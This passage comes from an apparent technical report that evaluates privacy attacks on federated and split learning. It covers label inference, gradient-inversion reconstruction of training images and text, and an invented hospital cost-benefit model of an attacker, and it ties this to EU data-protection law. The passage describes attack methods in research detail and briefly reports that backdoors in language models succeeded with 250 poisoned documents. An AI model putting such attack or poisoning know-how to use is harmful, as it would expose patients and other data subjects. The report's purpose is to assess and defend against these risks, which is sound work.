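Jiang and colleagues replace the labelled examples with computation. Their attacker first sorts its own records into as many clusters as there are labels. It then tries different assignments of labels to clusters, calculates the first update each would produce, and keeps the assignment whose update best matches the one it received. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, but a shortcut reduced the number of trial models to 190 and the running time to about 82 minutes.

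The accuracy of the clusters comes close to being a model-free baseline. It measures how well the attacker's data separates the people by label, and the only thing missing is which cluster has which label:

| Task, with the active party running the last layers | Accuracy of clusters | Accuracy of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, attacker has 28 of 30 features | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Credit approval, attacker has 5 of 10 features | 93.5% | 94.0% |
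| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 88.7% | 82.8% |

In this setting, the attacker learned little more from the protocol than which label belonged to each cluster. With two classes, that is a single yes-or-no answer, which the attacker could also get from one correctly clustered example with a known label. With the ten digits, an attacker who had a few labelled examples of each could label the clusters and reach nearly 88.7%, more than the attack achieved. The attack did better, at 94.0%, when the active party simply added up the parties' outputs.

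The attack therefore saves the attacker a handful of labels, which matters only if labels are very hard to get. It also fails if the features don't separate the classes. With only one feature of the credit data, the clusters were 48.7% accurate and the attack was 50.8% accurate.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare their attack with a baseline that always guesses the most common label. In the credit data, one label was about ten times as common as the other, so that baseline would be right about 91% of the time. The attack's 94.0% accuracy is only about three points higher, and the 81.2% it reached against a simpler model is lower. The comparison with the attack by Fu and colleagues is uninformative because Jiang and colleagues ran that attack without the labels it needs, which reduced it to guessing.

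When the active party runs the last layers, the new attack also assumes that all the parameters in those layers start with positive values. Developers normally start with a mix of positive and negative values, so an assessor should check the starting values before treating the attack as a threat.

### Do these attacks work only because the labels are obvious?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that the success of label inference attacks is largely an illusion. In their view, a passive party's part of the model mostly learns to describe its features, while the active party's part learns to connect them to labels. The attacks work on standard datasets because the features already fall into groups that match the labels: pictures of the digit 3, for example, look alike.

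To test this, they changed the labels so that they no longer matched the natural groups. For example, a model had to tell odd digits from even ones. For the attack by Fu and colleagues, the reported score fell from 93.90% to 18.66%, which looks like a collapse. But the paper rescales the scores on new tasks to account for easier guessing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{guessing rate, new task}} \times \text{guessing rate, original task}$$

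Guessing is right 50% of the time for odd and even, and 10% of the time for ten digits. Scaled by the ratio of these rates, an accuracy of 93.3% becomes a score of 18.66%, and even a perfect attack could score only 20%. Another way to allow for guessing is to measure how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy the attack closes. This share fell only from 93% for ten digits to 87% for odd and even. When the researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, the reported score fell from 29.62% to 23.52%, but the accuracy rose to 47.04%, and the share of the gap closed rose from 22% to 34%.

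Some of the failures were real. On photos of house numbers, a clustering attack fell from 20.50% to 9.56%, slightly worse than guessing even after rescaling. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose attack also depended on good clusters. The explanation is therefore plausible for attacks that rely on clusters alone, but the evidence for it is much weaker when attackers have labelled examples.

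Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that the attacks weakened as the mutual information between features and labels fell. Mutual information measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. It can't exceed the uncertainty in the label, which is about 3.3 bits for ten equally common digits and 1 bit when those digits are labelled only as odd or even. It therefore tends to fall when researchers merge classes, whether or not the remaining labels are harder to infer.

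A more direct test of the explanation would be a baseline attacker with the same features and labelled examples but without the trained part of the model. If it did equally well, the match between features and labels would fully explain the attack's success. The paper has no such baseline, but another of its experiments suggests that the trained part helps. The researchers kept the whole model the same size and moved three layers from the passive party, which is the attacker, to the active party. On CINIC-10, this cut the accuracy of the attack with labelled examples from 52.75% to 26.48%, while the model's own accuracy barely changed. The attacker had the same features in both cases, so much of the attack's success probably came from the layers the attacker lost.

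Someone assessing a vertical system can run the missing comparison before training starts. The baseline needs only the passive party's features, a few dozen labels, and the best available method for learning from few labels. If its accuracy is close to that expected of the finished model, the passive party can infer most of the labels without joining, and protecting the training protocol will do little to keep them secret.

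## Reconstructing training records: what prior data can and cannot supply

A reconstruction attack tries to recover a whole record, such as the photo or sentence that a client trained on, rather than a single label or attribute. Auxiliary data can help the attacker recover it from an update, but can also fill gaps with realistic details that were never in the record. In simulations with small images, a few thousand auxiliary images usually provided most of the benefit. Against several modern image networks, however, the attacker learned little from the updates, even when starting with part of the record.

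### Matching the client's update

Most reconstruction attacks on federated learning are forms of gradient inversion. The attacker, usually the server, looks for a record that would have produced the update a client sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(g(x),\, g^*\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $g^*$ is the update the server received, $g(x)$ is the update that a candidate record $x$ would produce, and $d$ measures the distance between them. $R$ is a penalty for implausible candidates, and $\lambda$ is its weight. For an image, the server starts from random noise. It then calculates $g(x)$ and changes every pixel slightly to bring the two updates closer, repeating these two steps thousands of times. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours smooth images and requires no auxiliary data.

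If a model is very simple, the server can recover a training record from the gradient without a search. Suppose a hospital trains a linear model on one patient's age and blood pressure. The gradient consists of three numbers: the prediction error times the age, the error times the blood pressure, and the error itself. If these are 30, 70 and 0.5, the server divides the first two by the third and gets an age of 60 and a blood pressure of 140.

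Now suppose the hospital adds up the gradients of two patients and sends 50, 130 and 1.0. Patients aged 60 and 40 with blood pressures of 140 and 120 fit these numbers if both errors are 0.5, but so do patients aged 55 and 45 with blood pressures of 135 and 125. With auxiliary data on other patients, the server could rule out pairs with impossible values, but it still couldn't tell which of two ordinary pairs the hospital had treated. A real network's update contains many more numbers than a small image, but several images may still fit it about equally well.

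### Auxiliary data as a prior and as training data

One use of auxiliary data is to narrow the search. The attacker trains a generator $G$, or downloads one, that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The attacker then searches for the $z$ whose image best explains the update:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z}\; d\big(g(G(z)),\, g^*\big)$$

Searching only among a generator's outputs skips almost all the images that look like noise, but it has trouble reaching a real image unlike any the generator learned from. GIAS, a 2021 attack, starts with this search and then adjusts the generator itself to get closer to the real image.

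*GI-PIP* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker constraint. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and restores it, on the auxiliary images. The autoencoder restores familiar patterns well and noise badly, so the difference between a candidate and its restored version can serve as the penalty $R$. The search can still reach any image, but images with unfamiliar textures get a higher penalty.

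Alternatively, the attacker can use the auxiliary data to train a model that maps updates straight back to records. In *Learning to Invert*, the server calculates the update that each auxiliary record would produce and trains an inversion model $h$ on the resulting pairs:

$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{aux}}} \big\lVert h(g(x)) - x \big\rVert^2$$

Training took about 1.5 hours on one graphics card for small images. The attacker would probably have to repeat some of this work as the shared model changes, because updates depend on the current model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) gives the server more power. In its attack, SEER, the server trains the shared model and a decoder together on auxiliary data, then sends clients the altered model.

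In split learning, the server doesn't have the client's layers, so it can't calculate which intermediate values a candidate image would produce. Zhu, Luo and colleagues solved this with SDAR, an attack described in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023). The server trains a substitute for the client's layers on auxiliary data, using another network to make the substitute's outputs resemble the client's real ones. It also trains a decoder to turn such outputs back into images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes a similar attack, FORA, which doesn't need labels.

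### Measures of image quality

Researchers mostly use four measures to compare a reconstruction with the original:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), where higher is better. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $10 \log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$. An MSE of 0.01 is 20 dB, and another 10 dB means a tenth of the error.
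- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two images. Despite the name, it is a distance, so lower is better.

A plain grey image is a useful baseline for MSE and PSNR. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a grey image has an MSE of about 0.06, or a PSNR of about 12 dB. An attack that scores below 12 dB on these images does worse than the grey image.

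SSIM can be misleading too. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the same photo from several networks. One reconstruction had recognisable structure and scored 0.387, while another showed only traces of colour yet scored 0.343. The researchers therefore also judged every result by eye, which is sensible but harder for others to reproduce.

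### What more data and closer data add

The table compares the published tests that varied the auxiliary data, all of which are simulations. In the federated ones, the client sends the gradient from a single batch, which is easier to invert than the result of several passes over its data. Results are comparable only within one attack, because the attacks differ in their access, target networks and measures. "None" means the auxiliary images came from the same collection as the client's but did not overlap with them.

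| Attack and target images | Data level | Distribution shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Invert*, 2022, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | None | MSE 0.004 |
| | 5,000 images | None | Nearly as good |
| | About 25,000 images plus synthetic ones | No classes in common | MSE 0.015 |
| GIAS, tested by Sun and colleagues, 2024, ImageNet | About 50,000 images | None | 13.36 dB |
| GI-PIP, same test | About 50,000 images | None | 16.12 dB |
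| Both, same test | More than 900,000 images | None | GIAS ahead |
| GIAS, same paper, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 animal images | None; Persian cats; trucks | 16.44; 13.34; 9.43 dB |
| GI-PIP, same test | 5,000 animal images | None; Persian cats; trucks | 18.62; 16.88; 13.12 dB |
| SEER, Garov and colleagues, 2023, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 images | None | An image from 80.6% of batches |
| | 25,000 images | None | An image from 95.8% of batches |
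| | 50,000 images | None | An image from 93.5% of batches |
| | 50,000 images | Target photos from another collection; skin lesions | An image from 80.2%; 98.0% of batches |
| SDAR, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, CIFAR-10 | As many images as the client | None | MSE 0.0212 |
| | 5% as many | None | MSE 0.0297 |
| SDAR, CIFAR-100 | As many as the client, before removing classes | None; 10 of 100 classes missing | MSE 0.0220; 0.0329 |
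| FORA, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, 2024, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 images | None; similar objects from another collection | 22.78; 22.19 dB |
| FORA, celebrity faces | 10,000 images | None; faces from another collection | 21.55; 17.11 dB |

Most of these attacks soon stop gaining much from extra images. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 images barely improved the inversion model. FORA worked almost as well with half of its auxiliary images, and only slightly worse with a fifth of them (1,000 images of objects or 2,000 of faces). SDAR's error rose by 40% when the server had 5% as many images as the client, but the reconstructions remained clear.

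SEER's gains were uneven. Its success rate fell from 92.2% with 5,000 images to 86.9% with 10,000, while average quality rose more steadily, from 21.5 dB with 2,500 images to 28.3 dB with 25,000. The attack tries to recover one image from each batch of 128, and a batch counts as a success if that image scores above 19 dB. A success rate of 95.8% therefore means the server recovered fewer than 1% of all the images.

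How the attacker uses the data can matter more than how much there is. Sun and colleagues used an auxiliary set of about 50,000 photos, which they describe as only 3.8% of ImageNet. With four images per batch, an attack with a total-variation penalty and no auxiliary data reached 13.69 dB. GIAS did slightly worse with the 50,000 photos, at 13.36 dB, while GI-PIP gained 2.43 dB from the same photos. GIAS overtook GI-PIP only when the attacker had more than 70% of the dataset. An assessor who tested only GIAS would wrongly conclude that 50,000 photos don't help an attacker.

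The comparison in split learning is similar. Zhu and colleagues also tested PCAT, an earlier attack, which had an MSE of 0.0568 when the attacker had as many images as the client. SDAR had about half that error with a twentieth as many images.

### When the data comes from the wrong population

Attacks that use generators lose the most accuracy when the attacker's data doesn't match the training records. When GIAS's generator had been trained only on animals, its score fell from 16.44 dB on other animals to 9.43 dB on trucks, which means the error was about five times as large. A plain grey square would score higher than GIAS did on trucks, and only slightly lower than GI-PIP, which scored 13.12 dB.

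Part of this decline may have nothing to do with the auxiliary data, because trucks may be harder to reconstruct than animals. Sun and colleagues didn't run an attack without auxiliary data on each set of targets, which would have tested this. But such an attack averaged 15.32 dB on CIFAR-10 images in batches of four, and trucks alone are unlikely to bring that down to 9.43 dB, so the generator probably led the search away from the correct images.

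Attacks that use auxiliary data to learn a mapping seem to tolerate a mismatch between that data and the private data better. On CIFAR-10, FORA's reconstruction quality fell by less than 2 dB when its auxiliary images contained no living things, and by less than 4 dB when they contained only living things. The FORA paper attributes this to the attack learning how the client's layers transform images, which doesn't require the classes to match.

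The clearest example comes from text. *Learning to Invert* included a test where the attacker had no real sentences and knew only how common each word was. The attacker made up random strings of words with the right frequencies and trained the inversion model on those. The table shows the share of words or word fragments recovered in the right position, with one text per update:

| Attacker's data | Single sentences, sentence classifier | Wikipedia text, language model |
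|---|---|---|
| None, gradient matching | 8.38% | 74.13% |
| Word frequencies only | 52.03% | 91.14% |
| Real text from the same source | 61.87% | 89.61% |

Word frequencies gave the attacker most of the benefit on the sentences and all of it on Wikipedia. Anyone can download such frequencies, so an operator who assumes that attackers need similar private texts would underestimate the risk. But the attacker without data also used a different method, so the first step in the table doesn't measure the value of word frequencies alone.

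Learning a mapping still requires suitable examples. For images from unfamiliar classes, the inversion model's error was very high until the researchers added synthetic images with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. Just 250 images from the right classes, mixed with thousands from the wrong ones, also reduced the error a lot. Against a defence that reduces every number in the update to its sign, this mixture brought the MSE to 0.02 or less, compared with 0.091 for the generative attack. As with membership inference, a few hundred matched records may be more useful than a much larger public dataset.

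FORA tolerated mismatched auxiliary data except when the images were faces. Using auxiliary faces from another collection lowered its reconstruction quality by 4.44 dB, which is nearly three times the error. The paper suggests that this happened because face collections differ in how people selected and aligned the photos. If alignment is the main reason, an attacker could recover some of the loss by cropping their own photos differently.

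SEER scored 98.0% on skin lesions after learning from animals and vehicles. This may partly reflect the measure rather than SEER's tolerance for different training data. Skin photos vary less from pixel to pixel than photos of objects do, so a rough guess scores better. Garov and colleagues give the same explanation for some of their high scores on artificially degraded images.

SDAR needs labelled images whose classes all occur in the client's data. With 10 of 100 classes missing, its average error rose by half. The error may be much higher than average for people or objects in the missing classes, which could be the rare cases an operator wants to protect.

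Split learning is much harder to attack without any auxiliary images. UnSplit, an attack that uses only knowledge of the client's network design, reached 10.48 dB on CIFAR-10, which is lower than a grey square would score. FORA reached 22.19 dB in the same setting. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a server that knows neither the type of data nor the client's network could reconstruct anything.

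Auxiliary data also stopped helping when the client kept more layers. With the same 5,000 images, FORA's score fell from 25.87 dB at the shallowest split to 10.45 dB at the deepest. The intermediate values had probably lost most of the detail at that depth, although a better attack might still have recovered some. SDAR remained effective at deep splits of another network.

### An attacker who already knows part of the answer

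Valadi and colleagues argue that the same limit applies to many federated systems. Their study, revised in 2026, grew out of a Swedish hospital pilot that did not continue after a regulator pointed out the risk of such attacks. They gave an honest-but-curious server very favourable conditions: one image per update, a single training step and known labels.

To find out how much prior knowledge could help, they let the attacker start from the true image mixed with noise:

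$$x(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, x_0 + \alpha\, x^*$$

Here $x_0$ is random noise and $x^*$ is the client's image. The attack starts from pure noise when $\alpha = 0$ and from the client's image when $\alpha = 1$. No real attacker has a degraded copy of the image they want to recover, so Valadi and colleagues treat this setup as an upper bound on what a prior can contribute.

On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered the image accurately from any starting image when the target was Swin-T or SwinV2-T, two networks that process an image in small windows. With ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the quality of the result depended on the quality of the starting image. For MaxViT-T, the LPIPS distance rose from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image became noisier. The results were still cleaner than the starting images, but the researchers attribute much of this to the total-variation penalty, which smooths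 any noisy image.

The attacker thus did not need prior knowledge to recover the image from the first two networks' updates. For the other three networks, the output mostly reflected what the attacker had supplied.

The researchers also tested whether the update can guide a search towards the true image. At many points between the noise and the true image, they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. For MaxViT-T, a random step did better 76% of the time, so the update gives little guidance to a search that starts from noise. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, this happened only 9% and 1% of the time, yet the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many different images match those updates about equally well, as with the two pairs of patients.

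### Which networks leaked

Small design choices, such as the mode used for batch normalisation, made a large difference to reconstruction. Batch normalisation is a common type of layer that rescales the values passing through a network, using the average and spread of the current batch in training mode and fixed values from earlier training in inference mode. Training mode generally hinders reconstruction because it makes the update depend on the client's images in a more complicated way.

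| Network | Conditions where it leaked | Conditions where it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each computation | Training mode, even with 16 small images per batch | |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each computation | Inference mode | Training mode |
| Swin-T | Small images; partly with one full-size image | Two full-size images |
| SwinV2-T | Small images | One full-size image |
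| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T, ConvNeXt-T | | Small images and one full-size image |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | Inference mode, faintly | Training mode |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | | Both modes |

The small images were 32 pixels wide and the full-size ones 224. For small images, the researchers had to adapt the first layers of the newer networks to discard less detail, and this change can itself create a leak. SwinV2-T, for instance, leaked only in its adapted form. Tests on CIFAR-10 can therefore overstate the risk to systems that train on full-size photos, so most of the tests of auxiliary data above are limited evidence about such systems.

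Adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction from Swin-T almost entirely to noise. This result can't be generalized to other models, because the effect was tested only on Swin-T, which leaked only partly even with one full-size image. One version of ResNet-18 leaked with batches of 16.

### Does the ceiling hold for attackers with a learned prior?

Valadi and colleagues excluded learned priors from their attacks, reasoning that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not know what the clients' data looks like. That is plausible for a rare type of medical scan, but much less so for faces, everyday objects or ordinary text. Attackers can download examples of those for free, and the FORA attack needed only about a thousand examples.

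Papers on attacks with learned priors also report better results. Valadi and colleagues cite GradViT, a 2022 attack that used a separate pre-trained network to reconstruct full-size images from the updates of vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. The GradViT paper found these networks more vulnerable than older designs. Valadi and colleagues say their own conclusions don't extend to such attacks.

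*GUIDE*, which uses a diffusion model to clean up the output of existing attacks, raised perceptual similarity by up to 46% on DreamSim, a newer measure designed to agree with human judgement. One example uses an update from 256 full-size photos, whereas the attack on Swin-T failed on an update from only two. But that example targeted VGG-16, an older network that Valadi and colleagues did not test, and the underlying attack exploits a particular kind of layer instead of relying on gradient matching alone. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and neither shows whether GUIDE would work against MaxViT-T.

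The test with partly revealed images isn't a true upper bound either. It gives the attacker a good starting point, but the search can then move to any image that fits the update, whereas a generator limits the search to realistic images at every step. This difference could matter for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, where the update usually pointed towards the true image but the search ended up elsewhere. A generator might lead the search to the true image, or it might just produce a more realistic wrong one. Valadi and colleagues leave tests with realistic priors to future work.

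They acknowledge other limits too. They tested one target image per setting and chose the full-size photo because Swin-T leaked it most, so another image might have exposed a different network. They also warn against applying their conclusions to common medical set-ups, whose small networks, low resolution and early normalisation resemble the cases that leaked. They tested only images, so the results may not apply to tables of patient data.

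Their evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that a server can generally reconstruct training photos from updates, but not to assure a hospital that its own small network is safe from an attacker with a thousand similar scans.

### Telling a recovered record from a plausible invention

A sharp, realistic reconstruction is weak evidence of a leak, because a generator can produce such images without any update. *GUIDE* notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that a reconstruction matches the client's data. Sun and colleagues show how a prior can dominate a reconstruction. As they increased the weight of their penalty, a reconstructed photo of a dog first became clearer. When the weight was too high, the texture of a cage in one corner filled the picture and the dog disappeared.

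An assessor has the original records and can test whether the details in a reconstruction come from the update or from the prior. The simplest test is to rerun the attack with the wrong update, such as one from a different patient's scan. This serves as the model-free baseline because the prior and the computing power stay the same. If the result is as close to the first patient's scan as before, the update contributed nothing.

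A matching test makes this easier to interpret. Suppose the assessor attacks the updates from 100 scans and checks which of the 100 originals each reconstruction most resembles. Random guessing would match about one correctly. If 40 reconstructions match their own originals, the updates reveal a lot about individual patients, even if every image is blurry. If only two match, the reconstructions are mostly invented, however convincing they look. The 100 patients should be similar in age, sex and type of scan, because otherwise a reconstruction could match its original on these broad features alone.

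Real attackers don't have the originals, so they can't calculate PSNR or run the matching test. They can check whether a reconstruction would produce the update they received, but as the example of the two patients shows, a good fit doesn't prove the reconstruction is correct. They can also repeat the attack with different starting noise and with generators trained on separate datasets. A shadow on the lung that appears every time is more likely to come from the patient than one that appears with only one generator, but it could still come from the generators if all the datasets contain many such shadows.

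Details that are hard to guess are much better evidence of a leak than predictable ones. An unusual scar in the right place on a reconstructed face is hard to explain without a leak, whereas any attacker could have predicted that the face would have two eyes. In text, a correct surname or test result is stronger evidence than a high share of correct words, many of which a language model could have guessed. An assessor should therefore score rare and sensitive details separately from overall similarity, and count how often the attack gets them wrong as well as right.

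## Assessing a system: from data levels to a decision

Most measurements so far come from benchmark datasets. Someone deciding whether to approve a particular system needs to identify the cheapest data that would let an attacker do unacceptable harm to it, and to judge whether anyone would pay for that data.

### The procedure

1. Name the harm and the attacker's position. "Privacy risk" is too vague to test. "An employee of the company that runs the server learns which patients were in treatment" is specific enough. The system's owners should also decide now how much harm they would accept, because it is tempting to move the limit after seeing the results.
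2. List the data levels the attacker could plausibly reach, plus one that seems slightly too generous.
3. Estimate what each level costs in money, time and legal exposure. Separate the costs the attacker pays once from those it pays again for every system.
4. At each level, run the strongest attack that suits it against exactly what the attacker would see. For a dishonest server, that means each client's update as well as the finished model.
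5. For inference attacks, subtract the model-free baseline at the same level. For poisoning, compare the result with a model trained without the attack.
6. Find the cheapest level at which the harm exceeds the limit.

Testing the most generous data level first often saves work. An attacker can always ignore some of its data, so the best attack with 5,000 records is at least as good as the best attack with 500. If the measured success falls as the data grows, the attack probably uses the data badly, and the assessor should try another one.

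Reconstruction attacks take a lot of computing to tune, so a quick screening test helps. Valadi and colleagues have a test that checks whether an update guides a search towards the true image, and they say it takes about 4,000 passes through the network. A full attack takes about 10,000 steps, or 100,000 with tuning.

A poisoning attacker can acquire participants as well as data, so each level should include both, such as "one compromised client's records and 20 fake clients".

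### Would the attack pay?

A simple model of the attacker's net benefit is

$$B(m) = V \cdot p(m) - C(m)$$

Here $m$ is the data level, $V$ is the value of complete success to the attacker, $p(m)$ is the share of that value the attacker can expect, and $C(m)$ is the total cost. An attacker who cares only about money will attack if $B(m)$ is positive for at least one level, and will choose the level where it is largest. Moving up a level is worthwhile only if the increase in $p(m)$, multiplied by $V$, exceeds the extra cost.

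If the attacker can reuse the data against several systems, $C(m)$ for each system includes only that system's share of the data's cost, plus whatever the attacker has to spend again on that system.

### An invented federation at four data levels

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Six hospitals train a model to predict liver damage from the blood tests of patients in treatment for alcohol dependence. Six is realistic, as *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 clients as typical for federations of hospitals or data centres.

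The attacker works for the company that runs the server and can see every hospital's updates. The attacker also has a stolen laboratory file with blood tests, but no diagnoses, for 20,000 people. The hospitals trained on 200 of these people, and anyone who learns which 200 also learns who was in treatment. The attacker could sell each correct name for $100, so $V$ is $20,000. The hospitals decide in advance to allow the model to help an attacker identify at most ten more patients than the attacker could without it.

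The attacker has the stolen file at every level, and only the reference records vary. The assessor sets the false-positive rate at 0.1%, so each attack also wrongly names about 20 people.

| Reference records | Patients found with the model | Patients found without it | Reusable cost | Cost for each federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | $0 | $500 |
| 50,000 public records of general patients | 8 | 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
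| 500 labelled records of similar patients | 40 | 4 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| 5,000 such records and a colluding hospital employee | 70 | 10 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

The baseline rises with the data because an attacker with records of treated patients can learn what their blood tests usually look like. Above this baseline, the model adds 2, 6, 36 and 60 identifications. The cheapest level that exceeds the hospitals' limit is therefore 500 matched records, which costs $9,000.

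Whether a profit-seeking attacker would spend that much depends on the circumstances:

| Reference records | Net benefit, one federation | Net benefit for each of ten federations | Net benefit, one federation, matched records public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$300 | −$300 | −$300 |
| 50,000 public records | −$1,200 | −$300 | −$1,200 |
| 500 matched records | −$5,000 | +$2,200 | +$3,000 |
| 5,000 matched records and a colluder | −$33,000 | −$6,000 | −$3,000 |

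With 500 matched records, the attacker finds 20% of the patients, worth $4,000, and loses $5,000 on a single federation. Against ten similar federations, the $8,000 spent on data works out to $800 per federation, and the attacker makes $22,000 in total. Three federations would be enough for a small profit. This assumes that each federation trained on the same number of people from the stolen file, and that the same 500 records resemble the patients in all of them.

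If a breach elsewhere puts the matched records online, the attacker no longer has to buy them, and the attack becomes profitable even against one federation. This happens even though the hospitals' model leaks the same amount of information as before.

The net benefit uses the full success rate because a correct name is worth the same to the attacker whether it comes from the model or from the blood tests alone. The hospitals' limit uses only the model's contribution. An attacker who already has the data will still compare attacking the model with guessing from the blood tests alone. With the 50,000 public records, attacking the model yields six more names, worth $600, but costs another $1,000, so guessing is more profitable. With 500 matched records, it yields 36 more names, worth $3,600, for the same $1,000, so attacking the model is more profitable.

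### When the calculation misleads

Many attackers aren't after money, so a loss like the −$5,000 in the table won't deter them. A former spouse may want to know about one person, and an intelligence service may pay far more than any list of names would sell for. For them, the assessor can replace the profit calculation with a budget and look for the strongest attack the attacker can afford. In the example, an attacker with $10,000 finds 20% of the patients, and one with $40,000 finds 35%.

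Even for a criminal who sells data, $V$ is usually a guess. It is safer to calculate the value at which the attack would break even:

$$V^* = \frac{C(m)}{p(m)}$$

This is $50,000 without reference records or with the public ones, $45,000 with 500 matched records, and about $114,000 with 5,000 and a colluder. The lowest figure is $225 per patient. The assessor then only has to judge whether a name could plausibly be worth more than $225, which is easier than choosing an exact price. A buyer who knows that a third of the 60 names are wrong would presumably pay less.

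An attack's success can also jump between two data levels. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors in language models failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so a test with only 100 would have wrongly suggested that the attack doesn't work. In the hospital example, success rises from 8 patients to 40 when the attacker moves to matched records, but nobody has tested 100 or 200 of these records. If 200 work as well as 500, the attack may cost much less than $9,000. The assessor should test additional levels where success changes most.

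A weak attack is the most serious problem because it makes $p(m)$ too low at every level. If a better method found 100 patients instead of 40 with the same 500 records, the attacker would make $1,000 on a single federation. Even when an attack stops improving with more data, the risk may still be growing.

Sometimes the attack fails only because of how the assessor ran it. Valadi and colleagues found that for one object detector, the quantity their attack minimises differed by only about one ten-billionth between the starting noise and the true image. Neural networks normally run with too few digits to register such a small difference, so the attack failed until they switched to higher precision. An assessor should first show that the attack works on a system known to leak, such as a deliberately overfitted model.

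### The legal test of reasonable means

European regulators have to answer a related question when they decide whether someone is identifiable from data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, not to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation that controls the data or by another person. The relevant factors include the cost and time needed for identification and the available technology.

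The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data-protection authorities. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Authorities have to judge each model separately, and several of the factors it lists correspond to parts of the procedure above:

| Factor in the EDPB's opinion | Where it appears in the procedure |
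|---|---|
| Who can get access to the model, and in what context | The attacker's position |
| Additional information that would allow identification | The data levels |
| Cost and time needed to obtain that information | The cost of each level |
| Features of the training data, model and training method | The measured success of the attack |
| Available technology and its development | The choice of attack and the review date |

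The legal standard is stricter than the hospitals' limit in one way. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could obtain personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for *every* person whose data went into it. A limit of ten extra identifications among 200 patients does not meet that standard, and a low average success rate may hide a few patients with unusual records who are easy to identify. A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but the GDPR applies, and the hospitals need a legal basis and suitable safeguards.

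The EDPB accepts that authorities may require different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Ideally, the documentation should include the threat model, the test results, and who ran the tests, when, and how.

Jebreel and colleagues cite Recital 26 to support their rule that an attack should take less effort than training the target. But the recital contains no such comparison. The important question is whether the effort is disproportionate for someone who might realistically attempt the attack.

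### What the court decided in 2025

The EU's highest court clarified the test on 4 September 2025 in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. After the collapse of Banco Popular, the SRB collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent 1,104 of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people.

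The EDPS argued that the comments remained personal data for everyone because the key existed somewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, according to its official press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Coded data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that cannot identify the people concerned. The SRB still had to tell people at the time of collection that it might share their comments, because the comments were personal data in its own hands.

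According to the full judgment, available from the legal database Lexploria, the comments would be personal data for Deloitte if it could identify who wrote them, including by cross-checking them with other information (auxiliary data, in this report's terms). If the SRB or Deloitte passed the comments on to someone who might reasonably be able to identify the writers, they would be personal data for that transfer. The court treats a means of identification as unlikely if it is prohibited by law or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

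The case did not involve machine learning, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital's update. The update may be personal data for a server operator who has a file of matching blood tests, even though it may reveal nothing about any identifiable patient to an operator with no other data.

### What has changed since

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, develop the test further. Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation. The EDPB now lists the people an organisation may have to consider, including rogue employees, relatives, unethical companies, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. It also wants assessors to weigh the value of the identified data against the cost and effort of obtaining it, along with the attacker's own risks. This is close to the comparison of $V \cdot p(m)$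 with $C(m)$, except that the value need not be financial.

Three points in the EDPB's draft are particularly relevant to federations. The EDPB warns against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It allows organisations to assume that people obey the law unless there is concrete evidence otherwise, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in similar situations. It also doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, so hospitals can't rely only on an agreement not to attack each other's updates.

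The draft also offers a simpler approach that ignores differences between potential attackers. It can lead an organisation to treat data as personal when the law would not require it, but it avoids arguments about what each party could do. An assessor who can't estimate an attacker's access to data could use the simpler approach as a cautious default.

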